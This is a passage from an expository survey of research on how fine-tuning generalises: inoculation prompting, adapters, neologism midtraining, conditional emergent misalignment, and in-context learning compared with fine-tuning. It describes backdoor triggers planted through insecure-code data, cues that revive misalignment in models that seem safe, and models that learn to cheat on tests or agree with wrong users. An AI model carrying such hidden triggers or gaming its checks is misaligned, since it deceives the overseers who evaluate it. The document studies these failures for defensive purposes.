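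OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had unintentionally favoured such metaphors. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions also rose without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as with it, although they remained much more common with it. Some of this spread may have come from later fine-tuning, because OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the text used for it, which the models could have learned from directly.

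If a model learns context-dependent policies, the cues that distinguish training from other situations should determine how far a change spreads. Two results fit this prediction: misalignment is stronger in answers formatted as code, and Askin and colleagues' results differ between tasks. Neither requires the fully separate policies that Barzdukas and colleagues built. A single tendency that varies in strength with the context would produce the same pattern, and the goblins seem to fit that explanation better.

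None of the explanations yet lets anyone reliably predict from a dataset what else it will change. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the effects of their fine-tuning, with and without a theory. Its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the results, and telling it to use a particular theory did not clearly help. Prompting a model to show the trait and measuring what else changed gave a better prediction, with a correlation of 0.58.

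## How instructions attached to training examples change what is learned

In Betley and colleagues' experiments, training GPT-4o on insecure code did not make it broadly misaligned if the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. In October 2025, two groups published a general method based on the same idea, called inoculation prompting. Developers add a request for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, and the trained model then shows that behaviour less when the request is absent.

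### The procedure

Suppose a set of fine-tuning examples shows a wanted and an unwanted behaviour together. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, rewrote the answers to simple mathematics problems so that they were all in Spanish and all in capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches a model both habits, which it then also shows in conversations that have nothing to do with mathematics. To teach it only the capitals, they did the following:

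1. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training prompt.
2. They trained the model to produce the original answers, still in Spanish and in capitals.
3. They removed the instruction and tested the model on ordinary prompts.

GPT-4.1 then almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals. The method requires no new answers or changes to the loss, but developers have to know which behaviour they want to avoid.

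### Why asking for a behaviour can weaken it

A simplified case with two possible responses, one showing the unwanted behaviour and one not, illustrates the proposed mechanism. The model gives each response a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If p is the probability of the unwanted response, and that response is the training answer, the loss is −ln p. The gradient then pushes the response's score up with a strength of

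1 − p

Suppose a model behaves in an unwanted way with probability p, and training on an example of that behaviour pushes p up with a strength of 1 − p. If p is 0.05 under an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.95. If an instruction to behave that way raises p to 0.80, the push falls to 0.20. Now suppose the training responses are in Spanish and in capitals. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish more likely but not capitals, so the push towards capitals stays strong. Training therefore does less to make the model speak Spanish in general, and more of the change is towards writing in capitals.

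Tan and colleagues tested whether an instruction's effect depends on what the model already associates with it. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, using each sentence as the inoculation prompt. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as explicitly mentioning the language did. It had no such effect before the model learned the association. "You are Alice" suppressed capitals less well, and the researchers do not explain the difference.

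The meaning of the instruction affects what the model learns. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with insecure code, an instruction describing a model whose code often has subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, but a placebo with nearly the same wording and no mention of errors did not. A rival explanation is that the model learns the unwanted behaviour in full but ties it to the instruction, so the behaviour disappears from ordinary tests only because the instruction is missing. If this were the only cause, any fixed sentence should have prevented the misalignment, including the placebo. The results don't rule out that the model also ties some of the behaviour to the instruction.

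### Insecure code, odd tastes and hidden triggers

Tan and colleagues placed "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training prompts of three datasets that make GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned. One contained insecure code, another contained answers that cheat on their tasks, and the third was apparently harmless, expressing only unpopular tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This single general instruction was enough to greatly reduce misaligned answers to unrelated questions in all three cases.

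The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, possibly because the instruction was to be malicious in general, not to write insecure code specifically. This result suits a developer who wants a narrow behaviour without its side effects, but a developer who wants secure code would need a different method.

Inoculation can also work against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches a model's behaviour. The researchers mixed 6,000 insecure answers, whose prompts all contained an unusual string of characters, with 6,000 secure ones whose prompts did not. After ordinary fine-tuning, the string made the model misaligned. This effect largely disappeared when every training example, secure or not, began with an instruction saying that the assistant is evil only when the prompt contains an unusual token, although the instruction did not name the string. An instruction that simply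 called the assistant evil was much less effective.

### Keeping a skill while avoiding a bad habit

Capitals are a poor proxy for the skills developers want from fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether models could still learn useful tasks from flawed answers.

| Model | Wanted skill | Unwanted behaviour | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
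| Qwen 2 7B (base model) | solving programming problems | code that only passes the visible test | more correct solutions, less cheating |
| Llama 3 8B | scoring restaurant reviews | higher scores for any review that mentions ambiance | best prompt recovers most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B | finding greatest common divisors | agreeing with users who are wrong | less agreement with most prompts that call the user correct, often slightly lower accuracy |
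| Qwen 2 7B (base model) | writing persuasive replies on Reddit | insulting replies | less harassment with four of five prompts, slightly more persuasive |

In the programming task, every training answer cheated by returning the value that the visible test expected. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model still solved more problems correctly after training than before. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it learned to follow instructions and write valid code from these answers without adopting their cheating.

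The restaurant reviews contained a shortcut of the kind that misled BERT. In training, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. The test reversed this relationship. Training contained no counterexamples, so the model could not learn from the data that the shortcut was unreliable. An instruction stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher scores provided much of the benefit that counterexamples would have. Instructions about food or shoe size were much less effective.

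Gemma's training data were ambiguous in a similar way, because the user's proposed answer was always correct. Telling the model during training to "behave as if" the answer was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement, so an instruction can reduce one behaviour without reducing a closely related one.

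Inoculating examples that did not contain the unwanted behaviour did not significantly reduce performance on the four tasks. But on a separate test of instruction-following, the model trained on harmless Reddit replies did worse with inoculation than without it.

### Choosing an instruction

If inoculation works by making the training answers less surprising, instructions that elicit more of the unwanted behaviour before training should offer better protection. Wichers and colleagues tested this across many instructions. The correlation between elicitation and protection was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 both for agreement with users and for cheating in Mixtral, another model they trained on the programming task. Developers can therefore test instructions on the original model and discard the weakest before training.

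The relationship has exceptions. No instruction made the original Qwen 2 model cheat in the tests, yet inoculation reduced its cheating after training. An instruction might have made cheating answers more likely, but not likely enough to appear in the tests, though the study does not establish this.

Wichers and colleagues also sketch a formula for the effect. Let T* be how strongly the training answers show a trait, and T_s how strongly the original model shows it when given the instruction. If training makes the model match its training answers, then the trait's level without the instruction changes by

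k × (T* − T_s)

where k measures how much of the change made under the instruction carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose the answers score 90 out of 100 for brevity, and the original model scores 20 normally and 80 when asked to be brief. With k equal to 1, ordinary training raises the score to 90, but training with the instruction raises it only from 20 to 30. An instruction that elicited a score of 95 would lower it to 15.

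The same formula applies to the wanted trait, so it predicts when inoculation will weaken that trait too. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers trained for playful and brief answers and inoculated against brevity. The model still learned most of the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. When they trained instead for empathetic and playful answers and inoculated against playfulness, it learned neither trait. Asking for a playful answer already makes the original model more empathetic, so the instruction reduced the push towards both traits. Across 32 comparisons in this setting, k was generally close to 1, though somewhat lower for large effects.

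A small k would keep the unwanted trait from carrying over, but it would also stop the wanted one. The formula uses a single k for all ordinary prompts, so it cannot represent a model that behaves well under most of them and badly under a few.

### When the test resembles the training context

Such models are easy to produce. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three remedies for emergent misalignment: diluting the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the behaviour seems acceptable. All three could make a model look safe on the usual questions. The researchers then added cues from the training context to those questions.

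| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | 0% | the sea or fishing | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | 0.4% or less | answer as a Python string | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | 2.1% or less | answer as a Python string | 31.2% |
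| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chat answers | GPT-4o | near 0% | answer as a Python string | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | question presented as class material | 7.1% |
| Insecure code with an inoculation prompt | GPT-4.1 | largely suppressed | various system prompts | up to 31% |

None of these cues asks for anything harmful except the reused instruction to be evil. The class-material prompt included a statement that the answer would not intentionally contain errors. Models trained on secure code gave misaligned answers close to 0% of the time with that prompt, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. The harmful answers also went well beyond insecure code or poisonous recipes, so the cue brought back the broad misalignment and not just the narrow habit.

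The evidence is strongest against dilution, which mixes insecure code with other training data. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4.1 showed almost no misalignment on the usual questions, but it gave misaligned answers 43.3% of the time when asked to answer with a Python string. With this cue, some misalignment appeared even when only 5% of the examples were insecure. Earlier work found that emergent misalignment requires at least 75% insecure examples, but that figure cannot serve as a general safety threshold because it depends on how researchers test the model.

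Later training on harmless examples did much better. The remaining 0.41% was about ten times the rate without the cue, but it was still very low and came mainly from two of the eight questions. For the code requested for teaching, GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the class-material prompt, so that result may depend on the model.

A surprising range of prompts could make inoculated models misaligned again. Tan and colleagues had already found that a system prompt about the security of the model's code could do this. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from inoculated models with the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1.

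Another experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life without naming him. The questions for those 90 answers all requested an unusual format. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler in 31% of its answers to prompts that used this format. Training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" worked in nine of ten runs, and most of those nine models then called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. When the instruction was added back to the prompt, they did so almost every time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had this effect. After training with a different inoculation prompt, which mentioned well-known people of the twentieth century, only instructions very similar to it triggered the behaviour, so the choice of instruction affects how widely the problem spreads.

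Dubiński and colleagues propose that a model can reduce its training loss both by changing its behaviour everywhere and by changing it in contexts like those in training. The remedies mostly counteract the general change. This would explain why the Python format still works as a cue after dilution. Nearly every harmful example was about code and the harmless ones were not, so the model could learn to choose which kind of answer to give from the context. If so, harmless examples that share the harmful ones' context should help more than the same number of unrelated chats, though these experiments do not compare the two.

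### Does this happen in realistic training?

Dubiński and colleagues contrast their findings with those of MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning at Anthropic. In this kind of training, a model learns from its own answers and usually reasons before giving them, whereas most of the fine-tuning experiments used answers from other sources and no reasoning.

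To test the first difference, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for such answers. When another model had written the training answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned responses to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time with the prompt restored at test time. The rate was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself under the same prompt, and similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered any misaligned responses. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

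Adding written reasoning to the training answers helped too. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the training prompt was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% after the researchers deleted it from the same answers. The reasoning often includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, so it may act as a further inoculation. An earlier dataset, produced without reasoning, led to a rate of 18.4%, so much of the improvement came from something other than the reasoning text.

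These results make the success at Anthropic more plausible, but they come from fine-tuning that only imitates parts of reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that after safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks.

### Replacing the instruction with removable weights

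A prompt that resembles the inoculation prompt can trigger the behaviour because the model sees prompts both in training and in use. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, supply the unwanted behaviour through extra weights instead, which they delete after training. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The method has three steps:

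1. Train one adapter on examples that show only the unwanted behaviour.
2. Freeze this adapter, and train a second one on the flawed task data while the first is active.
3. Delete the first adapter and use the model with the second.

Because the frozen first adapter already makes the unwanted answers likely, training teaches the second adapter less of the unwanted behaviour. In one test, the task data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, written in French, and the researchers wanted the model to learn French without becoming misaligned. They trained the first adapter on ordinary conversations in which another model had rewritten the answers to be misaligned. The final model used French about as much as one trained with inoculation prompting, but was less misaligned.

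Adapters also work when no instruction can elicit the behaviour. One dataset contained French answers encoded with a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. The model could not write this cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt did not stop the model from starting to learn it. With the adapter, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, although it had never seen an unencoded French word during that training. An adapter also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce any when asked.

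In three setups where inoculation prompting left hidden triggers, Riché and colleagues found no new triggers when they used the basic adapter method. They tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or referred to the topic of the training data. An automated search through conversations with the models also found none, but the researchers call this weak evidence that none exist.

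Suppressing the unwanted behaviour more strongly usually weakened the wanted behaviour too. Across nine setups, the basic adapter method retained less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting. Two variants learn when to reduce the frozen adapter's effect, which preserves more of the wanted behaviour but brings back some hidden triggers. The averages are too uncertain to show how much better the adapters are. The adapters also require examples of the unwanted behaviour on its own, although these can come from a different source than the task data.

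A control experiment gives some support to both explanations of inoculation. A frozen adapter with random weights had almost no effect. An adapter trained on an unrelated behaviour reduced the unwanted trait somewhat, but it also reduced the wanted one, as if the model had tied part of everything it learned to the adapter's presence. The adapter trained on the matching behaviour suppressed the unwanted trait most.

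### Giving a new word its meaning before fine-tuning

Another way to avoid accidental triggers is to use a word that no ordinary prompt contains. But a new word has no associations for the model, so the word cannot make any behaviour more likely until the model learns its meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) teach the model this meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training.

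Researchers added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model to represent a "quarantine" mode. They then trained the model on about 300 million tokens of invented documents in which AI systems behave badly in this mode and behave well otherwise. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned it on about 18,000 conversations containing dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, under system prompts that put the model in quarantine mode.

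When tested without the token, the model gave dangerous advice in 21% of its answers to new questions of the same kind, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same system prompts but without the special documents or the new token. Across six broader tests, average misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. The model still used harmless features of the training answers, such as German or Shakespearean language, to varying degrees.

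Ordinary inoculation prompting gave lower rates of dangerous advice and similar rates on the broader tests, without the cost of midtraining. The new token did not prevent accidental triggers either:

| System prompt at test time | Dangerous advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an AI assistant." | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
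| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

None of these prompts contained the token. Before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, all four prompts had led to almost no misalignment. The documents had explained the token in ordinary English, and the model evidently connected it to words with similar meanings. When the prompt contained the word "quarantine", the model gave dangerous advice about as often as the model that had received no special midtraining.

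More midtraining data did not solve the problem. Across runs with different amounts, the rate of dangerous advice was lowest at 300 million tokens, at 26%, and rose to 38% at 1.8 billion. This may be because the model learns the described misbehaviour more readily than the condition attached to it. The same settings did not work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one. Documents in which quarantine mode only made the AI talk about baking also reduced misalignment somewhat, so part of the effect probably comes from tying behaviour to any special context.

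When O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward only dangerous advice, midtraining on a mixture of bad behaviours prevented broad misalignment more consistently across runs than inoculation prompting did. This is the best result for midtraining, but it did not hold when they also rewarded a useful skill.

### Stating the intended rule

Developers could instead tell the model what they want it to do. Wichers and colleagues tested this on Gemma by adding, only at test time, a warning that the user might be wrong. They tried seven wordings, and the best reduced Gemma's agreement with wrong answers only slightly.

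Stating the rule during training should help only if the training answers follow it. If they break it, stating the rule has the opposite effect to inoculation. For example, if an instruction not to cheat lowers the probability of a cheating answer from 0.05 to 0.01, the push towards cheating rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and the model also practises ignoring the instruction. A method by Azarbal and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues describe, avoids this problem. The model first writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it, so it learns to behave well even when the instructions would let it misbehave.

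If the answers follow the rule, stating it can show which of several fitting rules the developer intends. This fits the finding that models improved on HANS when researchers told them the principle behind the inference task. But training doesn't push a model to use a statement that never changes. An agent told to "get the coin" in every CoinRun level could still earn full reward by running to the end, as long as the coin was always at the end. The words would matter if the agent were sometimes asked for a different object in the same level, just as the language tag mattered in behaviour-compatible training when it varied between English, French and German.

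Rewording an instruction is different from changing what it asks for. Users who requested insecure code for teaching worded their requests in many ways and gave various reasons, yet GPT-4.1 still became misaligned when a test prompt resembled these requests. O'Brien and colleagues likewise used several phrasings for quarantine mode, but accidental triggers still occurred. In each experiment, the model could tie its behaviour to the meaning that all the versions shared. Neither experiment compared varied wording with a single fixed wording, so we can't tell whether variety reduced the problem.

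In O'Brien and colleagues' second reinforcement-learning task, each prompt combined a request for advice with varying requirements, such as avoiding exclamation marks or ending every sentence with a certain word. The reward depended equally on how dangerous the advice was and on whether the answer met the requirements. Models learned to follow new requirements about as well with the inoculating system prompt as without it. But the requirements had always accompanied dangerous advice in training, and after midtraining with the quarantine token, adding new ones to the test questions made misaligned answers more common. With inoculation prompting, adding them made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that the inoculation prompt's explicit request for bad advice already accounted for the behaviour, so the model was less likely to associate it with the format.

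## How examples in a prompt generalise compared with examples in training

A model can learn from an example through fine-tuning or in context, from its prompt, and the two methods can lead to different answers from the same information. In 2024, Berglund and colleagues described a "reversal curse" in fine-tuned models. A model trained on a statement like "B's mother is A" could not answer "Who is A's son?", although models readily answer such questions when the statement is in the prompt.

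### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with learning from examples in the prompt, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one condition, they fine-tuned the model on a dataset and then asked it questions without showing it the data. In the other, they put the whole dataset in the prompt, or a random eighth of it for the largest datasets, because the model did worse as prompts got longer. The facts concerned fictional people or nonsense words, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining.

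| Training statements | Question | Prompt compared with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities, with the name before the description, such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" | Which name fits this description? | nearly perfect, against nearly zero |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Are glon less or more dangerous than femp? | somewhat better |
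| 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | How are troff and yomp related? | much better |
| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, written with nonsense words | Various reversals and deductions | moderately better |

On the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four names offered. The training data included a second group of celebrities, whose names sometimes came after their descriptions. The model always preferred names it had been trained to produce after a description, whatever the description said. It had learned which names can end a sentence, a shortcut that worked on all its training examples.

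The nonsense words may explain why the prompt had a smaller advantage on the comparisons. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model did much worse with the dataset in its prompt.

The articles followed the structure of real knowledge, in which dogs are mammals, mammals are warm-blooded, and so dogs are warm-blooded. Each wrong answer was true of something else in the dataset, so the model could not choose an answer just because it sounded plausible. On this dataset, fine-tuning alone did better than chance even on reversals, possibly because other facts support the reversed one. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the wings are a further clue that eagles are birds. Neither method did well when the only fact in the training data about a category was the larger category it belonged to.

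These results come from one family of models. In a smaller version with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning worked better than prompting on some tests, including the deductions from the articles. The advantage of prompting therefore depends on how well a model can use a long prompt.

### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

A model that can reverse a statement in its prompt can also write the reversed statement down. Lampinen and colleagues used this to improve fine-tuning. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse each training sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset and then one document, and asked what followed from that document given the rest. They added its answers to the training data before fine-tuning.

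Adding sentences that the original training data already implied raised the fine-tuned model's performance on the celebrity test from nearly zero to about the level of the model with the original data in its prompt. On many of the other tests, the fine-tuned model did better than the prompted one. It also improved on rephrased versions of facts it had been trained on directly. The method needs extra computation before training, but no new facts. Fine-tuning on the original sentences alone does not make their implications available when the model answers.

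Splitting the enlarged articles into separate sentences for training helped further. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a model can easily predict a rephrased fact when the article has already stated it, so the rephrasing has little effect on the weights. Similarly, a model learns less from examples of a behaviour when an inoculation prompt requests that behaviour.

### Why fine-tuning also produces false inferences

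A fine-tuned model can make some inferences from facts in its training text even when the prompt contains none of those facts. Suppose the training text states that Alice lives in France and speaks French, and that Raul lives in France. The model may then answer that Raul speaks French, although no training sentence says so. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. If the text had said that Alice codes in Java instead of speaking French, the model might answer that Raul codes in Java too.

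Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that generalisation and hallucination come from the same mechanism. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about people with invented names. Each dataset had five pairs, such as five cities each matched with a language. The training data gave both halves of a pair for 20% of the people and only the first half for the rest. The test asked for the missing half.

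The researchers ranked the possible answers by the probability the model assigned them, counting from 0 for the most probable. If a model ranked the five possible second halves above all other answers but in random order, the right one would have an average rank of 2.

| Pairing | Best model's average rank | Worst model's average rank |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
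| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |

All five models learned the real pairing almost perfectly. They also learned the arbitrary pairings to some extent, with an average rank below 2 in 17 of 20 cases, though some of these were barely better than guessing. Four people per pair, with both halves stated, could be enough for a model to learn an arbitrary pairing. Nothing in the training data contradicted the false rule, just as nothing contradicted the patterns that Yang and colleagues planted in a few images.

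To explain why so few examples are enough, Huang, Zhu and colleagues analysed a very small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. One of its matrices determines how strongly the model associates each person's name with each answer. Transformers normally store this matrix as the product of two others, which are trained separately. The researchers proved that, in their simplified setting, training the two separately favours the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This norm tends to be small when the matrix's columns repeat the same pattern. Training the product as a single matrix instead favours the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

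A two-by-two example shows the difference:

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 1 |
| Java | 1 | x |

The training data fix every entry except x. The Frobenius norm is √3 (about 1.73) when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, so a learner that minimises it leaves x at 0 and does not extend Alice's pattern to Raul. The nuclear norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and 2 when x is 1, so a learner that minimises it sets x to 1, which extends the pattern to Raul.

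The general theorem concerns the margin, the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds that of any other answer. On a scale where every training answer has a margin of at least 1, the margin for an unstated second half is at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people per pair with both halves stated and m_test the number with only the first. When 20% have both, the ratio is 1/4 and the margin is at least 0.5. It is above zero as long as even one person has both. With a single matrix, the right answer has no advantage over the other possible second halves. In an experiment with 80 people and 20 pairs, both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices answered the test questions correctly. The proof covers a network with one layer and fixed attention, so it suggests a cause for the behaviour of large models without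 establishing it.

Nothing in the data alone distinguishes the valid inference from the false one. Someone who knew nothing about France or Java, and heard that four residents of France all code in Java, might reasonably guess that Raul does too. The models did better on real languages than on wrong ones, probably because the real pairs matched what the models had learned in pretraining.

This kind of inference is also easier than the celebrity reversals. The question starts from a person's name, as the training sentences did, and several people share the same pair of facts. Each celebrity question started from a description that belonged to only one person.

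### How rare classes encourage learning from the prompt

A language model can learn from its prompt without being explicitly trained to do so. Chan, Santoro and colleagues traced this ability partly to how often items appear in the training data (*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, 2022). A word that is rare overall, such as a character's name in a novel, often occurs several times within a few pages. The model encounters the word too rarely to learn much about it in its weights, but can benefit from looking back at its recent uses.

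In one experiment, transformers were trained on sequences of handwritten characters from Omniglot. Each sequence had eight images with their labels, then a ninth image whose label the model had to predict. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth image's character had already appeared three times. A second character also appeared three times, so the model could not succeed by repeating the most common label. Each character had the same label throughout training, so in bursty sequences the model could either recall the label from training or copy it from earlier in the sequence.

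Two tests showed whether the model had learned to use the examples in the sequence or the information stored in its weights. The first gave arbitrary labels to characters that were absent from training, so the model had to use the examples. The second used familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence, so the model had to use its weights.

With a higher share of bursty sequences in training, models became better at learning from the sequence and worse at using what was stored in their weights. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Learning from the sequence required both burstiness and many rare characters. It also became stronger when a character's label could change from one sequence to another, or when its images varied more, because both make memorising harder. Some models first learned to use the sequence,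 then relied more on their weights as training continued.

In these experiments every character was equally common, and no model did well on both tests. Chan and colleagues then gave the characters unequal frequencies, with the x-th most common one appearing in proportion to

1/x^α

When α is 1, roughly its value for words in natural languages, the ten most common of 12,800 characters make up about 29% of the data and the thousandth about 0.01%. At this value, the model memorised the ten most common characters and could also learn new ones from the sequence. When α was 0, it learned only from the sequence, and when α was much higher, it relied on its weights. It did not memorise the rarer characters at any value of α. A rare example can therefore train a model to look things up in its prompt even if the model retains nothing about it.

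Whether a network learns from the sequence also depends on its design. Two older kinds of network, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, never did so, even with the same data and number of parameters.

### How much of a task space training must cover

Learning a new character from examples is still the same kind of task as in training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the task itself is outside the range covered in training.

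Their transformers had to predict a number y from a list of ten numbers x, given up to 50 earlier examples. Within each sequence, y was a weighted sum of the numbers in x:

y = w·x

The weights w define the task, and the model had to infer them from the examples. The researchers represented each task as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They drew the training tasks from a cap of all points within an angle φ of one pole, so φ = 180° covers the whole sphere. They trained a separate model for each φ that was a multiple of 15° and tested each one on tasks from every part of the sphere.

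When φ was below about 120°, models did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above about 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole, where the weights are nearly the negatives of those at the centre of the cap. Adding random noise to y raised the threshold to about 135°.

In ten dimensions, a 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere, so the models that handled every task had trained on most of the space. In three dimensions it covers only 75%, yet the threshold was still near 120°. The distance between the missing tasks and the familiar ones seems to matter more than the share of the space the missing tasks occupy. The threshold was also about the same for networks with two, three and ten layers.

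The specialised models made better predictions from fewer examples than least squares, the standard general method. Finding ten unknown weights normally requires ten exact examples, but a model trained on a small cap starts with a rough estimate of the weights. The ideal predictor for a small cap would never use weights outside it, because they have zero probability in training. The transformers did better on distant tasks than this predictor would, because they had not learned the limits of their training distribution perfectly.

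Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048. With few tasks, models memorised them and failed on new ones, even when the training tasks came from the whole sphere. To succeed across the sphere, models needed both many training tasks and a wide range of them. In Qin and colleagues' experiments on questions, a large number of examples did not make up for a lack of variety in sentence structure.

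The threshold is specific to this kind of task. It was about 135° in a classification task and 60° or 135° in a nonlinear one, depending on how the researchers chose the tasks. Other studies they cite found that transformers fail when the distribution of x changes, or when every test task is at right angles to all the training tasks. For tasks expressed in language, there is no agreed measure of distance from which to calculate a similar threshold.

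### New puzzles from a few demonstrations

Large language models are often tested on puzzles meant to be new to them. In ARC-AGI, a benchmark series from the organisation ARC Prize, each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the system has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a puzzle typically has two to six demonstrations, and the rule changes from one puzzle to the next.

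ARC-AGI-2, a harder version released in early 2025, keeps this format. In December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified on it was Claude Opus 4.5, with 37.6%. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 120 unpublished puzzles, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges some risk that these have leaked, because the tests send them to the companies' systems. On the later ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one test set-up and 99.9% with another that preserved more of its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. But ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to gather information by interacting with its surroundings, so these scores do not measure learning from a few given demonstrations.

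The ARC-AGI-2 result shows that a model can apply some unfamiliar rules after seeing a few demonstrations in the prompt, although Opus 4.5 failed on most of the puzzles. It does not show that fine-tuning on the same demonstrations would work as well. During the test, the model's weights do not change, and the model can compare a possible rule with every demonstration before it answers. Testing fine-tuning would require training a copy of the model on one puzzle's demonstrations, removing them from the prompt, and then asking for the new grid.

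Training on many other puzzles can also teach a model how to use demonstrations. Cognizant trained a 75-million-parameter transformer from scratch on ARC puzzles and also gave it a demonstration in its prompt. The company reports that the model solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but about 17% in ARC-AGI-2. Its training helped much less on the harder puzzles, even with a demonstration in the prompt.

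Lampinen and colleagues made a more direct comparison with an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions. One rule turned 35^x into x^35, and others specified how to combine the results. The test used combinations of functions that were absent from the examples. When there were few examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more to the prompt made little difference, while fine-tuning kept improving with more examples. The researchers call these results preliminary. They fine-tuned on only three datasets of each size, and they scored answers by how closely the text matched the correct expression, so a wrong answer could still score highly.

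## How performance on unfamiliar cases is measured

Suppose a test has 950 common cases and 50 rare ones. If a model answers 98% of the common cases and 20% of the rare ones correctly, it gets 941 of the 1,000 right, so its average accuracy is 94.1%. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group of cases where it does worst, is 20%.

The figure for the rare group is much less certain than the average. If a model gets a share p of n cases right, the 95% margin of error is about

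1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

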